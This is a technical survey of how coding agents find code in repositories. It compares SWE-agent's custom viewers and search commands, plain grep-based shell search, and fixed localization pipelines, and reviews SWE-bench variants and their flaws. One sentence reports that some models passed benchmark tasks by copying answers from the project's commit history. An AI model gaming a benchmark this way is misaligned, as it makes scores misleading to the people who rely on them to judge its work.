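# Repository navigation and code search tools for software-engineering agents

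## How a coding agent works on a repository

A coding agent is a language model that issues commands, reads the output, and continues until it submits a change to a project's source code. Often its task is to fix a bug that a user has reported. The bug may be in two or three lines of a project with thousands of files, so the agent has to find those lines before it can fix them. Agents do this with repository navigation and code search tools. Developers have built very different tools of this kind, and they disagree about which ones help.

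A repository contains a project's files and the history of every change to them. Many open-source projects host their repositories on GitHub, where users file issues to report bugs or request changes. A developer can address an issue by submitting a pull request, a proposed set of edits that the project's maintainers merge into the code if they accept it.

### The loop and the scaffold

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program, so developers wrap it in another program, called the scaffold, that can. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the scaffold three jobs: writing the prompts, turning the model's output into actions, and putting the result of each action into the next prompt.

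Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set-up in which the first prompt contains the issue, details of the repository, the available tools and a limit on how much text the model may use. The model replies with a command, such as one to list a folder. The scaffold runs the command on a working copy of the repository and sends back the output. This repeats until the model submits its change or reaches the limit.

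Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet only two tools, a shell (the text interface through which programmers run commands) and a file editor, and let the model decide the order of its work. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, put more work into the scaffold, writing special commands for searching, viewing and editing. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, cite a rise from 62.3% to 70.2% of tasks solved when Claude 3.7 ran in a custom scaffold. A score therefore always reflects both the model and the scaffold.

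Agent runs have become long. SWE-agent's successful runs with GPT-4 Turbo took a median of 12 turns. On a harder set of tasks, nilenso's *Reference Tables* reports a median of 53 steps for GPT-5 and 78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, including failed runs.

### Why the repository does not fit in the prompt

The instructions, the issue, and whatever output the scaffold has kept must all fit in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Anthropic's agent had a window of 200,000 tokens. *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of code search, draws on repositories that average 759 files and about 180,000 lines, not counting tests. The largest has 1.4 million lines. At roughly ten tokens per line, the average repository comes to about 1.8 million tokens, nine times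 what Anthropic's agent could hold.

A larger context window only partly solves the problem. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) filled Claude 2's prompt for each issue with files selected by BM25, a standard method of ranking documents by keyword. When they raised the limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, the average share of the right files included in the prompt rose from 30% to 51%, but the share of issues Claude 2 resolved fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. The model apparently did worse because it could not pick the faulty lines out of the rest of the code.

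Claude 2 is an old model, and the size of that effect probably does not carry over to current models. But processing irrelevant text takes computation with any model, and the text accumulates over a long run. SWE-agent therefore shortens every command output except the last five to a single line. Yang and colleagues found that it solved 18% of 300 tasks this way, compared with 15% when every output was kept in full.

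### How a GitHub issue becomes a test

To compare agents, researchers need bugs with known fixes. Jimenez and colleagues built the SWE-bench benchmark from the history of 12 popular Python projects. They collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests from each remaining pull request before and after applying the rest of the change. They discarded pull requests that would not install or run, and those where no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

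The agent receives the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, but does not see the tests. Once it submits a patch (a file listing the lines to add and remove), the benchmark's software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests: those that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, and those that passed both before and after. The patch resolves the issue only if every test passes. The resolve rate is the share of issues that an agent resolves. The developers' change, called the gold patch, is the reference answer, but the agent can write a different patch that works.

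SWE-bench now has many relatives, and four of them recur in research on code search:

- SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 tasks, mostly self-contained bug fixes, meant for cheaper and quicker trials.
- SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that survived a human review for vague issues and unfair tests, with three engineers to a task, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recounts.
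- SWE-Bench Pro is a separate set of 1,865 longer tasks from 41 repositories, for which Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) report gold patches averaging 107.4 lines across 4.1 files.
- SWE-bench-Live, which *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduced, grows continually as an automatic pipeline adds fresh issues; *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) lists 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories at its release.

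Others cover Java, issues that include images, and building new features. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) treats them all as one family of maintenance tasks that also includes fixing small bugs.

Most tasks in Verified are small bugs, though. Brand and Denain note that its reviewers expected an experienced engineer to need less than an hour for about 90% of the tasks, and that nearly half of all the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. Good search performance on Verified is therefore evidence that an agent can find small bugs in well-known code.

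The tests also have faults. Brand and Denain put the share of flawed tasks in Verified at 5% to 10%. OpenAI later audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Those make up 16% of the whole benchmark, and the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026 and recommended the public part of Pro. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of Pro's public tasks are also broken.

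By then the best models passed 80.3% of the public Pro tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If OpenAI's estimate that roughly 30 percent of the tasks are broken is right, the models must have passed many broken ones. Some tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied the answer from the project's commit history. A difference of a few points between two search tools on these benchmarks may therefore not mean that one is better.

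A more basic limit for studying search is that the resolve rate records whether a repair worked but not why it failed. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public Pro tasks and 15.7% of a set from private company code. They take low scores on the private set as a sign of how hard company codebases are to navigate, but pass-or-fail scores cannot separate that explanation from others. The model may have found the right code and written a bad fix, or it may have done better on the public set because it had met similar code in training.

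### Stages of a repair

*ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a common sequence of stages in agents that explore freely. The agent first finds the relevant code (localization), then triggers the reported fault, usually with a short script (reproduction). After editing the code, it tests that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken.

Real runs are less orderly. Every SWE-agent run began with the agent either creating a file, usually to reproduce the issue, or searching. For 156 of the 286 issues it resolved with GPT-4 Turbo, the agent began by creating a file, writing code into it and running it. The error message from such a script often names the function that failed, which the agent can then search for. From the fifth turn on, the agent mostly edited and ran code, but it kept returning to search, often because a rerun had produced an error elsewhere. Localization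 therefore depends partly on testing, and a tool that supports only the initial search covers only some of the navigation in a run.

Localization also happens at three levels, the file, the function and the line. The average gold patch in SWE-bench touches 1.7 files, 3 functions and 32.8 lines, in a codebase of about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. An agent can succeed at one level and fail at the next, for example by opening the right file, which in a large project can run to thousands of lines, but never reaching the faulty function. Zhang and colleagues find that modern tools already identify the right file well and differ mainly in how well they cover the relevant lines.

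An agent must read much more code than it must change. A fix to one function may depend on what its callers pass in, on a helper defined elsewhere, or on a convention that is clear only from the surrounding code. Zhang and colleagues tried to measure the difference using 848 issues that strong agents had resolved in at least two separate runs. For each issue, they marked the lines that every successful run had read, had a language model add a few passages that seemed essential, and checked the result by hand. On average, the gold patch changed 1.4 files, while the marked code covered 1,578 lines across 4.3 files.

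That is still less than 1% of the average repository, so search remains useful. The figure may include lines that agents didn't need, because agents share habits and can all read the same unnecessary code. Even so, it shows why a tool that returns only the code to edit may not give an agent enough information. Researchers call the code judged necessary for understanding and resolving an issue "gold context", and a tool's rating can depend on whether they score it against that or against the gold patch.

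### One issue from report to patch

Pylint is a program that checks Python code. Its `--notes` option takes a list of tags, such as TODO, and warns about each comment that starts with one. A user reported that the option ignored tags made only of punctuation. The issue became a SWE-bench task, and Yang and colleagues published the record of SWE-agent's run on it.

The agent first reproduced the problem by writing a file with two comments, one tagged `YES` and one tagged `???`, and running pylint, which gave a warning only for `YES`. Next it searched the repository for `--notes`, but the search failed twice because the underlying command parsed the dashes as the start of an option. A search for plain `notes` gave 24 matches in 11 files. Nine of the matches were in `pylint/checkers/misc.py`, so the agent opened that file and scrolled to lines 122–128, where pylint builds the pattern that recognises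 tags.

The pattern ended in `\b`, which matches only at the edge of a word, so it missed `???:`, which contains no word. The agent replaced `\b` with a condition that accepts any punctuation, space or line end after the tag. It ran pylint again, got both warnings, deleted its test file and submitted the fix. It had used six of its thirteen commands to find the code to change. Pylint's developers fixed the same pattern with a slightly narrower condition.

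The search was relatively easy because the issue named the option and that name appeared in the code. Many issues describe only a symptom, using words that don't appear anywhere near the faulty code.

### Where the approaches part

One approach, used in SWE-agent, is to build viewers and search commands suited to a language model and keep their output short. Another, used in Anthropic's two-tool agent, is to give a capable model an ordinary shell and a text-search command such as grep, on the view that it needs little else. Some developers replace free exploration with a fixed pipeline that narrows the search from file to function to line. Others process the repository in advance to produce a map of its main definitions, an index of where each name occurs, or a graph of which functions call which. Embedding retrieval converts passages of code into lists of numbers, so that a search can match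 an issue to code of similar meaning even when they share no words. Several groups train a separate model to search the repository and pass its findings to the model that writes the fix.

These schools disagree about whether the model or the developer should decide the next step. They also disagree about whether an index is worth building and keeping current while the agent edits the code, and whether matching by meaning finds anything that a few well-chosen text searches would miss. A specialised searcher may save space in the main model's context window, but it may also omit a detail that the main model would have used. These disagreements matter less if agents mostly find the right code already and then write the wrong fix, because even a perfect search tool would then raise the resolve rate only a little.

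## File viewers and search commands built for the model

Yang and colleagues designed SWE-agent in 2024 around the idea that a language model is a new kind of computer user. A code editor made for people, such as VSCode, has coloured text, search panels and menus. The models of 2024 could not operate such an interface directly, and they could not ignore the irrelevant parts of a crowded window as easily as a person does.

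The usual alternative was the Linux shell, which has its own problems for a model. `cat` prints a whole file, most of which is usually irrelevant to the issue. A model can print a chosen range of lines with `sed`, but to see the next hundred it must work out new line numbers and write the command again. Searching for a common word with `grep` can return a huge number of matches, and moving through folders with `cd` and `ls` uses up turns.

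Yang and colleagues therefore wrote a small set of commands with few options and short, consistent replies. They used the term "agent-computer interface" for the commands and the reply format together. To improve it, they looked for repeated mistakes in the records of trial runs, then changed the commands or added a tip to the prompt.

### Searching and reading in SWE-agent

SWE-agent has three search commands. `find_file` looks for a file by name, `search_dir` looks for text in every file under a folder, and `search_file` looks for text in one file. In a run on pvlib, a Python library for modelling solar power, a `search_dir` for `APPARENT_ZENITH_MODELS` found four matches in three files, but listed only the files and the number of matches in each. A `search_file` on the most promising file, `atmosphere.py`, then printed the two matching lines with their line numbers, 12 and 15.

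The folder search deliberately leaves out the matching lines. The SWE-agent paper reports that showing more context for each match confused the model. If a search produces more than 50 results, SWE-agent shows none of them and suggests a more specific query. This keeps the context window clear but requires an extra call to the model, a trade-off the paper acknowledges.

To read a file, the agent uses `open`, which shows at most 100 lines. This is a shortened view of a file from the algebra library SymPy, followed by the agent's edit:

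```
[File: solvers/diophantine.py (3093 lines total)]
(400 lines above)
401:  elif total_degree == 3:
      ...
404:  elif (total_degree > 3):
      ...
(2684 lines below)

edit 404:407
      ... replacement lines ...
end_of_edit
```

The model can tell where it is in the file from the counts of hidden lines. It can move with `scroll_up` and `scroll_down`, or jump to a line with `goto`. The prompt includes advice to use `goto` instead of scrolling repeatedly, for example by typing `goto 583` to reach line 583. GPT-4 Turbo often searched within a file instead of paging through it. After it opened a file, its next command was `search_file` 35% of the time, `edit` 25%, `scroll_down` 18% and `goto` 9%.

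The model copies line numbers from the file viewer into the `edit` command. SWE-agent then displays the changed region, so the model does not need another command to check the result. A syntax checker rejects any edit that would introduce an error such as bad indentation. SWE-agent then shows the model the error, the code as it would have looked after the edit, and the original code.

SWE-agent replaces every command output older than the last five with a line such as "Old output omitted (101 lines)", but keeps the model's own comments and commands. Besides saving tokens, this removes out-of-date copies of files. If an edit adds three lines, for example, older views show the wrong line number for everything below it. But an agent that needs code from an omitted output has to reopen the file.

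### What each part contributed

SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo resolved 12.47% of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks. The previous best system, which retrieved files once and then wrote a patch without any interaction, had resolved 3.8%. These scores are very low by current standards, but the experiments are still useful because Yang and colleagues changed one part of the interface at a time, using GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite.

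| Part of the interface | Version tested | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | Summarized search, 100-line window, editor with syntax check, last five outputs, demonstration | 18.0% |
| Search | Results shown one by one | 12.0% |
| Search | No special search commands | 15.7% |
| File viewer | 30-line window | 14.3% |
| File viewer | Whole file | 12.7% |
| Editor | No syntax check | 15.0% |
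| Editor | No special editor | 10.3% |
| History | All outputs kept in full | 15.0% |
| Prompt | No demonstration | 16.3% |

The one-by-one version of search copied the way people search in an editor. It showed a match with a few lines around it, and the agent typed `next` or `prev` to move between matches. When a search returned many matches, the agent tended to call `next` until it had inspected every one, even though seeing the surrounding lines should have saved a step by letting it start editing as soon as it saw the right code. The pylint search for `notes`, which had 24 matches, would have taken about 24 turns this way, twice the median length of a whole successful run. Agents used up their $4 budget per issue, or their context window, before finishing the repair.

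Agents without the special search commands did better because they still had the ordinary shell, including `grep` and `find`. `grep` can return too much output, but it returns it all in one turn. The 15.7% score therefore measures plain text search inside SWE-agent, and the special commands improved on it by only 2.3 points, or seven issues out of 300.

That difference is probably not just variation between runs, because six runs of the full system each resolved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the issues. It is less certain that the same gap would appear on another 300 issues. Although the total barely changed, the runs often resolved different issues, and together they resolved 32.7% of the issues at least once.

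The window size mattered more. A 30-line window often cannot hold a whole function, while showing the whole file puts the relevant lines among thousands of others. The best size seems to depend on the model. Before the main experiments, Yang and colleagues compared windows of 100 and 200 lines on 37 development issues, averaging five attempts at each setting. With their final choices for the other settings, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 15.1% of issues with 100 lines and 10.8% with 200, while Claude 3 Opus resolved 8.1% and 7.1%. At a slightly higher temperature (a setting for the randomness of the model's output) and with the full history kept, Claude's result with 200 lines matched its best with 100. The sample is small, but these results don't suggest that 100 lines is right for every model.

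Removing the editor hurt performance most. Agents then had to rewrite whole files or use `sed`, which is awkward for multi-line edits and prints nothing to confirm a change. They resolved 10.3% of the issues, slightly fewer than the 11.0% resolved by an agent with a plain shell and a demonstration. So the search commands and viewer brought no visible gain when editing was hard.

One explanation is that GPT-4 Turbo's main difficulty was changing the code, not finding it, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that about half of the failed runs ended in a wrong or too narrow fix. Another is that the viewer and editor were designed to work together, so removing one made the other less useful. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, it only weakly supports the idea that better search tools explain SWE-agent's success.

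### How large the gain over a plain shell was

Yang and colleagues highlighted SWE-agent's gain of 10.7 percentage points over an agent with only the default shell (18.0% of tasks resolved versus 7.33%). But SWE-agent's prompt included a demonstration, the record of a successful run on another task, and this shell agent's did not. With a demonstration, the shell agent resolved 11.0%, which reduces the gain to 7 points. Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues used this fairer baseline to report a 64% relative improvement.

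When neither agent had a demonstration, SWE-agent resolved 16.3%, 9 points more than the shell agent. The interface therefore added 7 to 9 points, depending on whether both agents had a demonstration. The demonstration raised the shell agent's score by 3.7 points and SWE-agent's by only 1.7, which is some evidence for the designers' claim that simple commands need less explanation.

A gain of 7 points was large when the total was 18%. A current model may not gain as much, because part of the interface made up for weaknesses of GPT-4 Turbo, such as its trouble with indentation and line arithmetic.

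### What later versions kept

Version 1.0 of SWE-agent (2025) turned the tools into bundles that users can swap. The original viewer and search commands are still available as two of these bundles, according to *SWE agent DEEP DIVE*, an outside guide to the code, but its sample configuration loads a different editor modelled on Anthropic's. The model gives this editor the exact text to replace and the new text, and the replacement works only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. Anthropic had tried several ways of specifying edits and found this one the most reliable. The model also no longer needs line numbers to edit, which removes one of the reasons for a special viewer.

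The SWE-agent project now recommends its much simpler mini-swe-agent as the default and keeps the original for people who want to experiment with tools and ways of shortening the history.

That shortening has held up better than the fixed window. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) tested it in SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified with five model configurations. Leaving out old outputs cost half as much as keeping everything. The agent also resolved as many issues as it did when a language model summarized the history, and sometimes slightly more. Summarizing is the more elaborate method, and OpenHands and Cursor use it. Combining the two methods cost 7% less than only leaving out outputs and 11% less than only summarizing.

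Model providers can reuse their processing of the start of a prompt if it has not changed since the last call. Replacing an old output changes the prompt partway through, so the provider must process everything after that point again. The sample configuration in *SWE agent DEEP DIVE* marks the history for this reuse.

OpenHands, another open-source agent, moved in a similar direction. Its early version worked through a shell, a web browser and a live Python session. With CodeAct 2.1, OpenHands switched to function calling, in which the model fills in a tool's named arguments instead of writing a command as free text, and fixed problems agents had moving between folders. A full redesign followed. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) explains that much of the old architecture dated from the project's first weeks, before models had structured tools of this kind.

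By July 2026, OpenHands' default tools no longer included the Python session. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which compares the code of several agents, lists the defaults as a terminal, a file editor, a task tracker and a browser. There is no separate search command, so the agent searches through the terminal. According to the file editor's description, reprinted in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), it shows the whole file with line numbers unless the model asks for a range. The whole-file view did worst in SWE-agent's viewer experiment.

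### How newer tools handle long files

Many tools from 2025 and 2026 show a lot of a file by default and limit the output only when the file is too long. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* shows a whole file or a range of lines, and since a July 2025 version, developers have been able to cap the number of characters it shows. Charmbracelet's *view.go* sets the Crush agent's `view` tool to read 2,000 lines at a time by default, twenty times the size of SWE-agent's window.

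Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also starts from the whole file. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, when a file exceeds the token limit, the model gets the first page, with a notice of how much it has received and how to request more. If the model asks for a range that is too long, it gets an error. The search tools resemble SWE-agent's more closely. `Grep` lists only the names of matching files unless the model asks for the lines, and `Glob`, which finds files by name, stops at 100 results and marks the list as incomplete. Unlike SWE-agent, `Glob` still shows those 100 results.

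Error messages also matter. Until a recent version, Claude Code's `Grep` returned "No files found" when it could not parse a search pattern, even if the text was in the repository. An agent could easily have concluded that the code did not exist. The tool now returns the actual error, so the model can correct the pattern.

When Roo Code, a coding assistant, truncates a long file, it adds a list of the method definitions so the model can request the lines of the method it needs. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) limits the output of every command. If the output exceeds 10,000 characters, the agent sees only the first and last 5,000, with advice to use a more selective search or view fewer lines. Truncation can remove the lines the agent was looking for, so the agent may need to follow that advice to find them.

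*TurnCost* (2026) examines 600 agent runs containing 56,164 command outputs, of which scaffolds had truncated only 518. Agents narrowed their next command 76.9% of the time when the truncation notice included advice such as narrowing the search, and 44.0% of the time when it only marked the output as incomplete. The second figure rests on just 50 cases, and the notices were not randomly assigned, so the true effect of the advice could be smaller. Still, the difference supports SWE-agent's early decision to pair its limit on results with a suggestion.

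Agents seem much less likely to ask for a second page. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) reports that no agent in its session logs ever requested the next part of a shortened tool response, although they could have. They went on to reasoning or editing instead. This isn't true of every tool, since GPT-4 Turbo did scroll through files in SWE-agent. But it is a good reason to put the most useful material first, because a model that is shown only the top of a file may never read the rest.

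SWE-agent rarely truncates outputs today because its default limit is high, at 100,000 characters per output, or about 25,000 tokens. The median output is roughly a hundredth of that. *TurnCost* credits the concise tools for keeping outputs short and concludes that compressing the outputs further would gain little.

*SWE-Edit* (2026) puts a second, cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, between the agent and the file. The agent describes the change it needs to make, and GPT-5-mini returns the relevant parts of the file. These contained 93.8% of the lines that the developers' fix changed, while leaving out 60.3% of the file. Keyword ranking with BM25 left out slightly more, 64.4%, but found only 53.7% of the changed lines, because a request in plain English shares few words with the code. The advantage was greatest for files of more than 300 lines. The test counted only changed lines, so it does not show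 whether GPT-5-mini also returned the surrounding code that an agent needs to understand them.

*CODESTRUCT* (2026) gives the agent a `readCode` command that follows the program's structure, so the agent can read a function or class without working out its line numbers. Removing this command lowered the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified by 7.8 points for Qwen3-32B, a small open model, and by 5.2 points for the stronger GPT-5-mini. Qwen3-32B also used 41% more input tokens because it fell back on reading whole files, while GPT-5-mini used only 7.6% more.

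These losses probably overstate how much `readCode` helps. Without it, Qwen3-32B did worse than with an ordinary text interface, much as SWE-agent without its editor did slightly worse than an agent with a plain shell. An agent missing one tool from a set designed to work together can do worse than one that never had the set. A better test of what a special interface adds is to compare it with a complete, well-prompted agent that uses ordinary tools.

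## Plain shell search

In 2025, SWE-agent's developers released mini-swe-agent, which gives the model only bash, the standard Linux shell. Its core is about 100 lines of Python. The developers say on its page that they put a lot of emphasis on special tools in 2024, but that more capable models no longer need much of this.

The model finds code with `grep` and `find`, prints parts of files with commands such as `sed`, and edits files through the shell. mini-swe-agent runs each command in a fresh process, so a `cd` in one command has no effect on the next. It also keeps every output in the history, whereas SWE-agent shortens old ones. The SWE-bench team uses mini-swe-agent for a "bash only" leaderboard because scores from a scaffold this simple depend mostly on the model.

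Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* (2025) reports that the team tried several embedding-based search tools but found that `grep` and `find` "were sufficient". In March 2025 its agent resolved 65.4% of SWE-bench Verified, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write candidate fixes and OpenAI's o1 to choose among them. The post gives no scores for the search trials, but the finding deserves some weight because it runs against the commercial interest of Augment, which sells a coding assistant built around a search index. Augment limits the finding to SWE-bench and calls embedding tools critical for its product.

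Very early versions of Claude Code used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up relevant passages in an index and adds them to the prompt. The team then let the model search for itself with `grep` and `glob`. Boris Cherny, the tool's lead engineer, described the change in a May 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Claude Code*. He said the new approach beat everything else "by a lot", but the evidence he gave for this influential decision is thin. The team judged mostly by "vibes", with some internal benchmarks for which he gave no figures.

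Claude Code has since moved even closer to the plain shell. In April 2026, its native Mac and Linux builds replaced the separate `Glob` and `Grep` tools with two fast search programs that the model runs through bash, according to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026*. OpenAI's Codex similarly prompts its model to prefer ripgrep, a faster version of `grep`, according to *Why Coding Agents Still Use grep as Their Search Backbone*.

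### From an issue to the faulty function

The model searches for a word, reads the matches, revises its idea of where the fault is and searches again. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern grep-first search.

One of their test cases comes from Django. A Django "converter" turns part of a web address into a value. A user reported that when a converter raised the error `Http404`, debug mode gave a general server error instead of the detailed "technical 404" page. An agent could get from this report to the fault in four commands:

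```
grep -rn "resolve" django/
grep -rn "technical_404" django/
grep -n -A 40 "def technical_404_response" django/views/debug.py
grep -rn "class Resolver404" django/
```

The first command searches every file in the `django` folder and prints the matching lines with their line numbers. `resolve` is a natural guess because Django "resolves" an address to find the code that handles it. But the word is common, and the agent in the study got 83 matches for it.

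A rarer string works better. The issue mentions a technical 404 page, and Python programmers usually join words with underscores, so the model can try searching for `technical_404`. This finds the function `technical_404_response` in `django/views/debug.py` and the code that calls it.

The third command prints the start of that function. To build the page, the function resolves the address again, which runs the converter a second time. The function catches only `Resolver404`. The last command finds the definition of `Resolver404`, which shows that it is a subclass of `Http404`. The converter raised the more general `Http404`, so the function doesn't catch it and crashes. Catching `Http404` instead fixes the bug.

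Lin and colleagues' agent also found `technical_404_response`, but its search was less direct. It followed the `resolve` matches through the address-handling code and strayed into another file, `base.py`. Much of the skill in grep-first search is choosing a string that is both distinctive and likely to exist.

### Why developers prefer it

The main appeal of plain shell search is that there is no index to build or maintain. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) describes how an index can fall behind a busy team and return a function renamed two weeks ago, with no sign that the result is out of date. `grep` reads the files as they are now, including any edits the agent has just made. Cherny also gave security as a reason. An index has to be stored somewhere, and a company may not want a copy of its code on another firm's server.

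Text search also works on any language, and on the configuration files, scripts and documentation alongside the code. A tool that analyses the program's structure needs support for each language, and may fail if the code is half-edited or a dependency is missing. `grep` works even when the code doesn't run. When it errs, it usually returns too much, and *Why Coding Agents Still Use grep as Their Search Backbone* argues that this is the safer kind of error, since a model can discard irrelevant lines but cannot recover a result the search missed.

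Exact matching suits code because a name has to be written the same way wherever it is used. If an error message contains `technical_404_response`, a search for that string will find the definition and every place that uses the name directly. Models have also had much practice with shell commands, both in pretraining and in later training as agents. In a pilot on 20 tasks, Lin and colleagues offered their agent an optional tool for looking up which functions call which, but the agent mostly kept using `grep`.

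Lin and colleagues compared Codex, which searched by text, with LocAgent, which navigates a graph of the code, on 274 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. Both agents used the same model and limits. They counted a task as a success if the agent's top five functions included every function that needed changing. Codex succeeded on 83.2% of tasks and LocAgent on 59.5%. Some of the gap may come from the model's familiarity with the shell or from other differences between the two agents.

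### How mini-swe-agent compares with SWE-agent

With Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, the two agents came out almost level on SWE-bench Verified. mini-swe-agent resolved 64.9% of the tasks, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), and SWE-agent 66.6%, according to *Confucius Code Agent* (2025). Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* (2026) lists results from February 2026 for six newer models:

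| Model | SWE-agent | mini-swe-agent | SWE-agent's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 77.8% | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8% | 70.4% | 4.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2% | 70.4% | 3.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.2% | 70.8% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6% | 71.1% | −0.5 |

SWE-agent leads by 3 points on average, but some of the gaps are probably noise. For example, *Confucius Code Agent* reports 70.6% for mini-swe-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is 2.2 points higher than the figure in the table. SWE-agent also gives the model a special editor, so its search tools may account for little of the remaining lead. Still, "not needed" is a bit too strong as a claim about every model, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 did clearly better with SWE-agent whichever mini-swe-agent figure is used.

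The choice of model now affects the score far more than a gap of this size. mini-swe-agent resolved 52.8% of the tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. By September 2026 it had reached 97.0% with Claude Opus 5, and Vals AI (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026) had stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores were so close to the maximum. Some of the tasks are flawed, so a score of 97% can't purely measure search and repair, but it does show that a model doesn't need special search tools to do well on this benchmark.

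Vals AI also ran some models in commercial agents. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 88.6% of the tasks in mini-swe-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 resolved 82.6% in mini-swe-agent and 76.4% in Codex. The minimal agent was also much more expensive. With Claude, it cost $1.92 per task and took over nine minutes, compared with $0.67 and a little over two minutes in Claude Code. Longer runs may explain the higher scores. Claude Code and Codex also search by text, so these results provide little evidence about other search methods.

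### What text search misses

A text search matches only the words the model gives it. offnote's *The Surprising Return of Boring Tools* gives the example of an agent searching for "send mail" when the code uses "dispatch notification". The post argues that codebases contain plenty of clues connecting the two terms, such as function names, tests and error messages. This argument is reasonable for well-named code but weaker for a vague request about an unfamiliar system. Augment found that the prompts developers write are much less descriptive than SWE-bench issues.

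Common words cause the opposite problem, too many matches. Anthropic concedes that searching for a common function name in a large codebase can return thousands, and that Claude then fills its context window opening files to see which matter. It recommends connecting Claude Code to a language server, the program that lets a code editor jump to a function's definition, so the agent can search for one particular function instead of every use of its name. It also advises teams to write short guides to their codebases, because Claude Code works best when it starts with some information about where to look.

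Text search can be slow in very large repositories. Developers at Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, saw single ripgrep searches take more than 15 seconds. They then built an index for text search, which gives up some of the simplicity that made `grep` attractive.

A list of matching lines also doesn't show which functions call each other or which class inherits from which, so the agent must work this out with more searches. In a case from the plotting library Matplotlib, the fix involved two methods of a class called `Grid`. Lin and colleagues' agent reached a small helper function, searched for `Grid __init__` and got 47 matches. Python classes commonly have a method called `__init__`, and the agent missed the right one.

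Lin and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding code comments that listed each function's callers and each class's related classes, then letting the agent search as before. Its success rate on Lite rose from 83.2% to 85.4%. So the missing structure does lower the success rate, but not by much for a strong model working on small bugs.

*Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) gives a harder example. Joobandi wrote it for Augment, which was by then promoting its index. The example is an issue with how Ansible, a tool for managing servers, handled BCrypt, a password-hashing method. `grep` easily found the high-level functions, and most agents stopped there, but the fix belonged in a low-level function that one of the tests called directly. Augment's agent found that function through the index. This is a single case that Augment chose, and across the whole benchmark its agent beat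 Claude Code by only 2 points with the same model. Some agents may also have written a sensible fix at a higher level and failed because the hidden test called the low-level function.

### Searching again

Supporters of `grep` often reply to these objections that if a search fails, the agent can try another. Colin Flaherty, who worked on Augment's SWE-bench agent, makes this case in jxnl.co's *Why Grep Beat Embeddings in Our SWE-Bench Agent (Lessons from Augment)*. The agent kept trying different searches until it found what it needed, which made up for its simple tools. A better search tool may therefore find more on the first attempt without raising the final score.

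Repeated runs give this reply some support. Lin and colleagues ran their text-search agent ten times on each of 50 Lite tasks, favouring tasks where the added comments had changed the result. On average, a run found all the needed functions on 74% of the tasks, but at least one of the ten runs did so on 90%. So in many of the failed runs, text search could have reached the right code, but the agent took a wrong turn or stopped too early.

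But persistence only helps if the agent notices that it should search again. When a search returns nothing or too many matches, the agent has an obvious reason to change the query. In the Ansible case, the agents had found relevant code and had no clear reason to keep looking.

Plain shell search also uses many tool calls and tokens. The text-search agent averaged 35 tool calls and about 406,000 input tokens per Lite task just to find the code that needed repair. Zilliz's *Why I’m Against Claude Code’s Grep-Only Retrieval?* mainly criticizes this token use. Zilliz sells a database for embeddings, so it has an interest in the argument, but Cherny also named token use and delay as drawbacks of Claude Code's approach.

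Flaherty expects agents to need embeddings as well as `grep` for very large codebases, text such as chat messages, and outside code that the model hasn't memorised. His preferred design still lets the agent search repeatedly, with embedding search as one more tool it can call.

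## Fixed localization pipelines

With all the tools described so far, the model decides what to do next. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether this is necessary. Their program, also called Agentless, gives the model the same sequence of questions for every issue: which files look suspicious, which classes and functions in those files, which lines, and what the new code should be. The model cannot run a command, open another file or go back to an earlier question. Ordinary code prepares each prompt and includes the answer in the next one.

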